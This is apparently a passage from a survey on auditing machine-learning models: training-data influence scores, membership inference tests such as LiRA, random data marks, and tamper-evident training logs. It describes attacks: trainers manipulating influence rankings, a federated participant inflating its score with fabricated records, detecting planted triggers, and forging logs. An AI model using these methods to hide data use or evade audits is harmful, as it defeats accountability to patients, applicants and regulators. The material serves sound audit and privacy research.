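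Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether a single record's effect on small image classifiers could be distinguished from the randomness of training. They trained models with and without each record, using ten random starting points and five late checkpoints from each run, and tested whether the record's effect on each test image differed from zero. They reported p-values, which give the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the record made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. With a training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.69, or 0.49 when the starting point was fixed and only the batches varied. With 150 handwritten digits, an easier task, the average was 0.33, or 0.025 with a fixed starting point. A few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent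 effect under every random seed, and Nguyen and colleagues advise people to trust scores only for such pairs. Both training sets were tiny, and a single record usually matters even less in a large one.

Seeds also distort the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the distortion:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

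Here $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset, $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to data, and $\rho$ is the score without seed noise. The formula is for ordinary correlation, which differed from rank correlation by at most about 0.02 in their tests. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would therefore score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. Zhang and colleagues used one retraining per subset to get TRAK's score of 0.32 on their cats-and-dogs classifier, so that score may understate how well TRAK does on that task. Vary and colleagues show that two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

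Another way to reduce noise is to pair the runs, so that models trained with and without a record have the same starting parameters and the same batches, apart from the missing record. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method of storing compressed gradients, did this with a small version of GPT-2, 1,024 text sequences and 50 seeds. For each seed, one model was trained on all the sequences and 50 others each left out one sequence chosen at random, for a total of 2,550 runs. The rank correlation between the scores and the true effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, an established rival. Both are clearly better than chance but much too weak to support a finding about one person's record. The scores were also averaged over 50 models, whereas an investigator normally has only one.

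The same researchers then removed groups of sequences from the full set of 232,585 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. Removing the 128 top-scoring sequences for a passage raised the model's perplexity on it by 0.87 on average. Removing the top 10% raised it by 7.87, while removing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2.65, even though the model then trained for fewer steps. They tested only ten passages, but the scores evidently separated helpful groups from harmful ones.

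### This model or models like it?

A refused applicant could be asking about the model that refused her or about how such models generally treat cases like hers. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC for the first question. The bank could answer it directly by retraining the model with the original seed and without the disputed record. But if the applicant's case was close to the cut-off, removing almost any record might have changed the decision.

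Two other papers define influence as a change in the whole range of models that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) includes records that make predictions more variable without changing their average. *f-INE* (2025) measures how easily the outputs of models trained with and without the record can be told apart. Under either definition, a record could have almost no influence even if it changed the bank's actual decision and lost the applicant her loan.

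The original Data Shapley gives a record the same value for every model that the same training procedure could produce. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that scores records for one specific model during training, with almost no extra computation. But the developers need to have the cases they want to explain before training starts, and a bank doesn't know in advance who will complain.

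### Large language models

Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model hundreds of times to check a score is impractical, so researchers use substitutes. *LoRIF* takes one training step on the top-scoring records and measures how much more probable the text in question becomes. It also uses another language model to rate how relevant the top record is to each of 1,000 queries. For Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, the top record was rated completely irrelevant in 16% of cases with LoRIF and 41% with LoGra. A record can have influence without looking relevant, but it would be of little use to an investigator.

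A better test is to teach a model something it could have learned from only one place. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and checked whether each method could find the documents that taught them. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact was in one document, but less than 10% when each was in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard text search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout. It had an advantage because the invented names were unique, which is rarely true of the codes in a patient's history.

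Part of the problem is that records the model fits well have small gradients. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Their results may explain some of the inconsistency in the field. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that no method was best at all three of their tasks.

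### Recording gradients during training

*Traceprop*, which Nautiyal published in September 2026, avoids the extra pass through the training data that most of these methods need, by saving a compressed gradient for each record as the program computes it, together with the statistics needed to estimate curvature. The table shows how much it added to the time for fine-tuning Pythia models, compared with the fastest configuration of LogIX:

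| Parameters | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 11.3% | 27.0% |

LogIX's default configuration added 148% to the time for the smaller model because it needs a separate pass through the data. Nautiyal warns against reading the rise from 2.6% to 11.3% as a trend, since the two models used different number formats. He looked for the cause of the rise but didn't find it. Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters in both models.

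The scores were as good as LogIX's on a small model trained from scratch, with an LDS of 0.641 against 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, every method failed, and the best LDS was 0.07. Seed noise limited any method to an estimated 0.17, though that estimate was very uncertain. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs, so it hardly depends on any single fine-tuning record. If so, developers who fine-tune a large general model for a hospital will often find little influence to measure.

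Nautiyal also tested whether scores could find records that he had deliberately corrupted. For wrong labels, he used each record's influence on itself, which ranked a random mislabelled record above a random correct one 79.5% of the time. The length of the gradient gave the same figure, because the basic self-influence score is that length squared. A more elaborate score based on TRAK reached 78.1%, and the plain loss reached 70.5%. For records with a planted trigger, comparing the model's internal representations worked better than any influence score, although he leaves out the figures because that run failed one of its own checks.

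*Traceprop* therefore improves speed but not accuracy. For accountability, its most useful feature may be that it stores the source file and row with each gradient, so an investigator can go straight from a high score to the record's history.

### Credit data and chest X-rays

Scores are more reliable for simple models. For linear and logistic models on tabular data, *Traceprop* reached an LDS of 0.62 to 0.88. It did less well at identifying which data source lay behind a prediction. On 1.3 million Lending Club loans, it picked the right source 67% of the time, against 62% for a simpler measure that ignored the training records. On Home Credit, another credit dataset, the figures were 57% and 52%. On a bank's marketing data, *Traceprop* did slightly worse than the simpler measure.

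*Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* tested whether scores could help find labelling errors. Three radiologists relabelled 300 chest X-rays from the training set of a pneumonia detector. By majority vote, 65 of the 100 images with the lowest scores were mislabelled, compared with 20 of 100 random images. A hospital that checked the lowest-scoring images first would find errors more than three times as fast as one that checked at random. Deleting those images unchecked would be a mistake, because about a third had no confirmed error. Of the 100 images with the highest scores, 22 were also mislabelled, so a high score did not indicate that a label was correct.

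Some questions in medicine concern a whole dataset rather than a single record. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) trains a model on three collections of chest X-rays in turn, estimates the effect of each stage, and checks the estimates against the results of retraining without that stage. A hospital could use the same design to check whether a purchased batch of images made its detector worse.

### Duplicates and "but for" causation

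Leave-one-out retraining is a "but for" test of whether the bank would have refused an applicant without a given record. If the training data contains two identical copies of a false default, and either is enough for a refusal, removing one copy doesn't change the decision, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The same could happen with the two copies of the mislabelled X-ray.

Data Shapley handles this case better. If the records are added to the training set in random order, whichever copy comes first causes the refusal. Each copy comes first half the time, so each gets a value of ½. But if the model refuses her only when both records are present, whichever comes second causes the refusal, and each still gets ½.

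| | Either record is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one record | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each record | ½ | ½ |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values don't distinguish between a case where either of two records is enough to produce an output and one where both are needed. Each record gets 0.5 in both cases. A "but for" test, which removes one record at a time, misses the first case because the remaining record still produces the output. An investigator therefore needs to remove the records both separately and together. Shapley values also shrink as copies of a record multiply. If any one of 100 copies is enough to produce the output, each gets 0.01, and none looks important.

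Real models usually show a milder version of this. If the regression contains the point (3, 6) twice, the slope is 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.140, but removing both lowers it by 0.783, almost six times as much. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), scoring records one at a time can also distort rankings by counting near-duplicates more than once, so they crowd the top of the list.

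Nobody can test every possible group of records, so an investigator has to find the likely ones by other means. A search for similar text or images may be enough. In the hospital example, a per-record trace would show that the faulty merge had made two training rows from one X-ray, and the hospital could then remove both.

### Influence is not fault

Even a perfectly measured influence does not show whether a record was accurate or whether the developer had permission to use it. The point (3, 6) has the largest effect in the regression because it is unusual, but it may be correct. Doctors would likewise want one patient with a rare complication to affect the forecast for the next patient who has it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), on image generators, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

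### Changing the scores by changing the model

Whoever trains a model can also manipulate the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, assume that the data is fixed and the scores are calculated honestly, but that the trainer chooses the parameters with the scores in mind. They trained simple classifiers on features from three image datasets and tried to move randomly chosen records to the top of the influence ranking. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the records, depending on the dataset, while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. They also prove that some records can't reach the top under any choice of parameters.

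Yadav and colleagues' second attack only multiplied all the parameters of a logistic regression by a constant. This left the model's yes-or-no decisions unchanged but altered its confidence and therefore its gradients. With a constant of 5, for example, the model's confidence in a correct classification would rise from 73% to 99.3%, cutting the error to a fortieth. They then gave the altered influence scores to a procedure that uses such scores to make models fairer. On standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending, the gap between groups in the resulting models was up to 16 percentage points wider than without the attack.

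A bank would more likely want to hide a record than promote it. Yadav and colleagues didn't test hiding a record, but promoting other records lowers its rank. An auditor who compared only accuracy would notice little. She could check whether the parameters minimise the training loss, which would expose the multiplication trick, or ask for cryptographic proof that the bank trained the model as it said.

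Scores can shift without any dishonest intent. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to pay authors according to their influence on a language model's output in *FU-AUTHOR*. They trained a small model on 20 books, 15 of which would earn money for their authors. Then they trained it further on those 15 while making it partly unlearn the other five. The share of payments owed for the 15 books fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though an independent party did the scoring. The factor $1 - p$ is again the cause. The model had learned the 15 books better, so their gradients shrank.

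The strongest version of this attack reduced the model's accuracy at predicting tokens in the authors' books from 68% to 48%. Extra training on those books alone reduced accuracy only to 61% and still cut the authors' share by 9.1% and 6.9%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' records could similarly lower those patients' scores unintentionally.

In distributed training, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which may also score each participant's contribution. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, show how one participant can inflate its score. It generates artificial records of the kinds its own data lacks, such as a diagnosis that none of its patients has. It adjusts them until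 their gradients match the direction and size of the shared model's recent changes, then trains on them alongside its real records. The participant's score rose, most of the others' scores fell, and the model stayed as accurate as before. Checks for unusual parameter changes didn't detect the attack.

The artificial records may have helped the model, in which case the server measured their influence correctly. But a hospital consortium that divided its funding by these scores would be paying for records of patients who don't exist. The scores can't show whether the records behind each change are real, so the consortium would have to check this separately.

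### Lead, ranking or proof

An influence score used as a lead only has to save an investigator time. Tripling the rate at which radiologists find wrong labels is worthwhile even if a third of the records flagged turn out to be correctly labelled. The essential check is to compare the record with its source, such as the original scan or the lender's account. Methods that need less computation, such as the loss, the length of the gradient or a text search, sometimes do as well, so they are worth trying first.

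A ranking that decides who gets paid or which supplier loses a contract needs more evidence than the scores alone. The organisation should publish a linear datamodeling score (LDS) for the same kind of model, with the number of retrainings per subset, and group near-duplicate records before ranking them. It should also retrain the model without the top-ranked records, then without the same number of randomly chosen records, because removing any data may make a model worse. If the party that trains the model gains from the result, someone independent has to check both the training and the scores.

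Proving that a record caused a decision requires retraining. Suppose a bank trains three versions of its model with each of 20 seeds: one with the false default, one without it and all its copies, and one with the same number of random records removed instead. If the applicant is refused 19 times with the false default, 4 times without it, and 19 times without the random records, the false default is very probably the reason. If the figures are 19, 18 and 19, it probably isn't. The bank should also repeat the comparison with the original seed, since that seed was used to train the model used to refuse her. This might take an afternoon for boosted trees. Nobody will retrain a model that cost millions to train over one complaint, so in that case the score can only suggest which records to investigate.

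## Can an outsider show that a record was used?

Retraining and influence scores both depend on the developer's cooperation. A patient who suspects that a company trained its pneumonia detector on her X-ray may have only the X-ray and permission to run images through the finished model. She can still look for signs that the model fits her X-ray better than it would if the X-ray had not been in the training data.

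*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes the first attempt to infer whether a record was used to train a machine-learning model. The researchers trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions on its own training records differ from its predictions on other records. The attack worked on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the datasets came from hospital discharges, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

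### Comparing the model with other models

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss on a record is some evidence that the developer trained on it. But easy records have a low loss anyway. Almost any detector will label an obviously healthy chest X-ray "clear" with confidence, whether or not it was trained on that X-ray.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by working out how the model would treat the record in each case. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) has four steps:

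1. Gather data similar to the developer's and train many reference models on random samples of it, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Note the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These values roughly follow a bell curve, which the probabilities themselves do not.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models trained with the record and another to the values from the models trained without it.
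4. Calculate $\phi$ for the model under investigation, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 95% for both Ruth's X-ray and Omar's, so that $\phi$ is 2.94 for each. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

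| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Average $\phi$ in models trained with the X-ray | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average $\phi$ in models trained without it | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.6 | 0.97 |

Ruth's X-ray is hard to classify, and models that were not trained on it are usually much less confident about it than the detector is. The detector's confidence is therefore 6.6 times as likely if the company used her X-ray as if it did not. Omar's X-ray is easy to classify, so the same confidence is no evidence either way.

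Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets. A model for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take one machine about a day. The same models can then be used to test every record.

A regulator who can inspect a model's parameters can also run tests that require its gradients, which outsiders without that access cannot compute. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes one such test, GradAudit, for models that combine images and text. The advantage may be small, however. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), tests that use only a model's outputs do nearly as well, because the final loss on a record is the best single predictor of whether it was used.

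### How often would the test accuse wrongly?

A membership test has a true-positive rate, the share of used records that it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of unused records that it flags by mistake. Overall accuracy does not separate the two. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Carlini and colleagues found that a plain loss threshold was right about 60% of the time on an even mix of used and unused images. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, came from the training set.

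"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends fixing a very low false-positive rate and measuring what share of the used records a test still finds. At a rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. It found 1.4% of the training sentences for a small language model. The plain loss threshold found almost none in all three cases.

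Take a test that catches 10% of used records and wrongly flags 0.1% of unused ones, and apply it to 100,000 candidate records:

| | 1% were used | 50% were used |
|---|---|---|
| Used records | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Used and flagged | 100 | 5,000 |
| Unused but flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged record was used | 50% | 99% |
| Chance that an unflagged record was used | 0.9% | 47% |

If a test flags 10% of used records and 0.1% of unused ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a record was used by 100. The final odds also depend on the starting odds, which have to come from other evidence, such as a hospital's announcement that it supplied half its scans. A test that flagged 60% of used records and 40% of unused ones would multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising an even chance to 60%, which should not be accepted as grounds for an accusation.

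Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces false accusations if enough people run the test. Among 10,000 patients whose records the company never used, the test would flag about ten, and those ten are the ones who would complain. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) warns that trying several tests and reporting the most damning result has a similar effect. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offers a method that limits the share of flags that are wrong, which is 50% in the first column of the table and 1% in the second. However, the investigator needs records known to be outside the training set to calibrate this method.

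### Can anyone measure the false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most attempts at proof fail this requirement. In a dispute, the relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the test would flag a model that the same developer had trained in the same way on the same data, but without the disputed record. To measure it, an investigator would have to retrain the model many times without that record. Outsiders do not know a large commercial model's training data or procedure, and could not afford the retraining anyway.

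The usual substitute is to run the test on other records that the developer can't have used, for instance because they are newer than the model. But newer records may differ in other ways. A news article from after the cut-off mentions later events, so a model may find it less predictable than an older article even if it trained on neither. The same could happen with X-rays if the hospital had replaced its scanner in between. Such differences can be hard to see. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found hidden differences between the used and unused images in standard benchmarks.

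Comparing only records from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the problem, but it limits the test to records from those few weeks. The developer may also have collected the data earlier than the official date.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept back. Zhang, Das and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the books' publication spread the name across the web. The same problem arises with medical records, on a smaller scale. If Ruth's GP copied a paragraph of her hospital letter into the GP notes, a model trained only on the notes would appear to have been trained on the letter.

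Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flagged unused records that closely resembled a used one. They imagine an auditor who presents test results to a judge. The accused company could discredit the results by pointing to the high false-positive rate among similar records, and the auditor would have no good answer. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can detect that a model has memorised a group of similar records, but not which of them the developer used. If Ruth had two X-rays that week and consented to the use of only one, a flag on the other would be weak evidence that it was used.

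The argument is strongest against large models with secret training data. A regulator with legal power to obtain the data and code of a small diagnostic model could retrain it without the record and measure the false-positive rate directly. But that regulator could usually just search the data for the record. In practice, the people who most need a membership test can't calibrate it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats this as the realistic case. It assumes an auditor who has one deployed model and can't train others, which rules out LiRA and the other strong tests.

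### Large models

The signal is also weaker in large models. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, developers train these models on more data for fewer epochs, so the models fit each record less closely.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, checked whether earlier failures were due to weak tests. They ran LiRA in full on language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. LiRA did better than chance, but in practical settings its area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a random used record scores higher than a random unused one, so chance gives 0.5. Even an AUC of 0.7 would not show that the test can identify anyone safely, because the AUC averages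 over all false-positive rates, and most of them are too high to support an accusation.

Many researchers have therefore turned from single records to whole datasets, where faint signals add up. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How much of my dataset did you use?*, estimate the proportion of a dataset that a developer used by correcting for the test's errors. Suppose a hospital runs the test from the table on all its records and it flags 3.07% of them. This matches the result expected if the developer used 30% of the records, since the test should flag 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, make such estimates for image generators without reference models or records known to be unused. A hospital could use such an estimate to enforce a contract with a supplier, but Ruth would learn only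 that there was a 30% chance her own record was used.

### Marks chosen at random

Zhang, Das and colleagues don't think proof is impossible. They suggest that the owner add a random mark to the data before releasing it. A news site might hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. Later, the site calculates the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives (or a random sample of them), and ranks the results. If the model never trained on the article, it has no connection to the draw, so the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible marks and a rule that accuses the developer when the real mark ranks in the top $k$,

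$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If outsiders accuse a developer only when the real number is in the top 1%, the false accusation rate is therefore at most 1% for any model and training method. The test doesn't need a reference model. The mark must be meaningless and hidden so that people don't quote it elsewhere, as they did with Harry Potter.

Some researchers accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark text by favouring certain words according to a secret key, then check the model's output for the same bias. Or someone can get the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt. Reproducing a patient's record this way would be strong evidence that it was used, but also a new breach of her privacy.

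Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, built a test of this kind for whole datasets. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025), in *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, extended it to single images. It works as follows:

1. The owner makes 1,000 copies of an image, each with different small changes to its pixels. A program chooses the changes to make the copies as distinct as possible to a neural network while keeping each close to the original.
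2. She publishes one copy, chosen at random, and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a suspect model appears, she runs any membership test on the copies and ranks them by score.
4. She concludes that the developer used her image if the published copy ranks high enough.

She can compare the copies in random order and stop as soon as the result is clear. Stopping early usually invalidates a statistical test, but this one reserves part of its allowed error rate to account for it. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) reserves 0.1 percentage points. To keep false accusations below 5%, the published copy must then rank in the top 49 of the 1,000. For a limit of 1% it must rank in the top 9, and for 0.2% it must rank first.

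Huang's dissertation reports how often the test detected a single image that was in the training set:

| Limit on false accusations | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.2% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% |

The guarantee against false accusations is solid, but the test fails to detect most images that were used. A positive result is also not overwhelming evidence by itself. At the strictest limit on false accusations on CIFAR-100, it multiplies the odds of use by about 15, which would raise an even chance to 94% but a 1% chance only to about 14%. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images, the detection rate for one image was barely above the limit on false accusations. The rate was clearly higher once an owner had 16 marked images in the training set. A patient with one scan in a large collection therefore has poor odds of detecting its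 use.

Tests on unmarked data did about as well as marking when the investigator had a reference model trained on data very similar to the developer's. When the reference model was trained on an eighth as much data with a different balance of categories, the best of these tests found only 2.25% of the CIFAR-100 images at a 1% false-positive rate. Marking is therefore most useful to investigators who can't imitate the developer's model, including most outsiders.

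A developer can make the use of marked data harder to detect, but this does not raise the risk of a false accusation. Adding a second layer of marks to the training images cut detection on CIFAR-100 from 28.2% to 12.6% at the 5% limit, and reduced the model's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Training with the added noise of differential privacy cut detection to 9.2% and accuracy from 75.5% to 65.8%, though owners with 64 marked images still succeeded 85% of the time against that defence. A later chapter, however, presents AcidWash, a way to clean marked data before training, and finds that a developer can weaken detection while keeping the model useful.

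*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) presents a rival marking method for ordinary users. It criticises the dataset-level version for assuming that an owner can mark 1% to 10% of the training data. A developer who gathers data from many sources will rarely take that much from one person.

### Marks in text and in patient records

Marking has worked better for text used in fine-tuning. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a method that hides pairs of invisible characters in documents, a "cue" and a "reply". The auditor prompts the model with the cue, checks whether it produces the reply, and compares the result with those for pairs that were never published. The method detected 96.7% of the marked documents with no false positives, but stripping out invisible characters would defeat it.

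The owner should insist on comparing the published mark with unpublished ones, because this ranking test requires only that the published mark was drawn fairly. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead uses a t-test to compare the model's average log-probability for marked passages with its average for matched controls. The t-test's false-positive rate is exact only as the number of passages approaches infinity, and it depends on how well the controls are matched. For the ranking test, the owner should be able to prove that the draw was fair, for instance by publishing a commitment to the full list of marks beforehand. Otherwise the developer can reply that the owner picked the winning mark after seeing the model's scores.

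All of this is too late for data already released, unless it happens to contain random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the text used to train language models contains such strings, in the form of cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of similar strings for comparison. But if the same hash appears on several pages, a positive result doesn't show which page the developer used.

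These methods suit high-risk systems less well. Ruth never handles her X-ray before the hospital passes it on, so the hospital would have to mark it, and radiologists may object to altered pixels in a diagnostic image. A loan application can't hold a hidden mark, because changing an income at random would falsify it. Foresight's vocabulary has no symbols for random strings, so a string hidden in a patient's file would never reach the model. A hospital or bank could add a few invented people with randomly chosen details to the data it supplies. That could show that the recipient had trained on the batch, but not that it had used any real person's record.

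The evidence from medical data is also thin. Carlini and colleagues count the hospital discharge data from 2016 among "toy datasets" too simple to test privacy meaningfully. Nearly all the detection rates above come from photographs of animals and everyday objects. Scans of the same organ look far more alike, which would make the problem of near-copies worse. But a patient with a rare disease may be easier to detect because her record stands out.

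### After the result

Because the test examines the finished model, a positive result doesn't show whether the company used Ruth's X-ray before or after she withdrew her consent, or in which version of the model it first appeared. It also doesn't connect her X-ray to any decision. The test depends on how closely the model fits a record, so it would probably miss an X-ray that the developers used only for validation.

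A negative result is harder to interpret. In the table of 100,000 records, half of which were used, a record that was not flagged still had a 47% chance of having been used, down from 50%. Showing that a record was not used requires a test that hardly ever misses a used one. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures separately how many unused records a test can clear while missing very few used ones. The plain loss threshold has some merit on this measure, since the 1% of images with the highest loss in the CIFAR-10 experiment were all unused. However, most records do not have such an extreme loss, and a developer who wanted to hide a record's use could train the model to do badly on it.

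The same caution applies when a regulator tests a whole model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* calculates how much leakage a test under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on anonymisation could miss. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Chance alone would produce one flag on average, so she needs at least four flags to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. She has a 95% chance of getting that many only if the attack can flag about 0.8% of the training records. In a dataset the size of Foresight's, that is more than 400,000 people, and the test would not reliably detect the exposure of slightly fewer.

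After a deletion request, too, the test can show that a record still affects a model but not that the effect is gone. Huang and colleagues applied their 2025 method to models after unlearning, which is meant to remove a record's effect without full retraining. They found that neither of two leading techniques had removed the effect from image classifiers or from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Had they found no trace, the records might still have affected the models too weakly for the test to detect. To show that a record was never used, the developer would have to open the training data and logs to inspection, or supply a proof that others can check.

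## How can anyone check that a training log is true and complete?

Suppose Ruth asks the hospital whether it trained its pneumonia detector on her X-ray, and the hospital shows her a log that doesn't list it as training data. Someone may have deleted its entry after training. The program may have recorded the X-ray as "test" even though it trained on it. Or the hospital may have trained on it with logging switched off. The log is good evidence only if nobody has changed it, its entries were true when written, and it leaves nothing out. Cryptography can expose later changes with very little computation, but truth and completeness are much harder to check.

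### A fingerprint of the whole log

SHA-256, which FG-Trac also uses to make pseudonyms, turns any file into a 32-byte fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many log entries into one. Take four entries:

- $e_1$: Ruth, training set
- $e_2$: Omar, validation set
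- $e_3$: Lena, removed by filter
- $e_4$: Sam, test set

The hospital hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one is left. With $\|$ for joining two strings:

$$h_i = H(e_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad r = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

The hospital publishes only the root, $r$. When Ruth asks about her X-ray, it gives her $e_1$, $h_2$ and $h_{34}$. She computes $h_1$ from her entry, $h_{12}$ from $h_1$ and $h_2$, and then the root from $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, which should match the published one. If anyone had changed her entry to "not used", $h_1$ would be different, and so would every hash above it, including the root. Each extra level doubles the number of entries, so a tree of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels. Ruth would then need her entry and 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

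As with hashed NHS numbers, she could guess the contents of Omar's entry and check each guess against $h_2$, unless the hospital adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Where to publish the root

If the hospital kept the root to itself, it could edit the log and compute a new root. The hospital could instead send the root to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. This is simple, but Ruth then has to trust that the service won't backdate a signature or lose its signing key. The hospital could also have two different logs stamped on the same day and later produce whichever suited it.

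FG-Trac writes its roots to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold copies of. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so if someone altered an old root, its block would no longer match the hash in the next one, and anyone could find the change by comparing copies. Anyone can also see every root the hospital has posted, which makes a second version of the log harder to hide, provided that the hospital can't post under several names. For a single hospital, a regulator's public register of roots would probably work just as well.

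The timing of the commitments matters more than the choice of ledger. Chen and colleagues describe the commitments as periodic, but their published procedure makes one only after the last epoch, so an operator could edit the log freely throughout training. Committing after every epoch would leave less time for such edits but require one more hash each time.

A Merkle tree, like any commitment, protects false entries as well as true ones, and it has no record of an X-ray that the program never logged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not address operators who deliberately bypass or suppress logging before the commitment.

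### Rerunning parts of the training

One way to check whether a log is true is to compare it with the model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check for disputes over who trained a model and for training done by a contractor. The developer saves checkpoints and notes which records it used between them. An auditor loads the checkpoint $W_t$, trains for $k$ steps on the records listed, and compares her result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the developer's next checkpoint:

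$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two sets of parameters. The tolerance $\delta$ is needed because the auditor's hardware may round numbers differently. To save time, she reruns only some intervals, such as those with the largest parameter changes, where she is most likely to detect a fake.

Jia and colleagues considered a thief who falsely claims to have trained someone else's model. They counted a forged log as a success only if making it took less computing than honest training. A hospital that wants to hide Ruth's record has already trained the model and may be willing to use as much computing again to forge a log.

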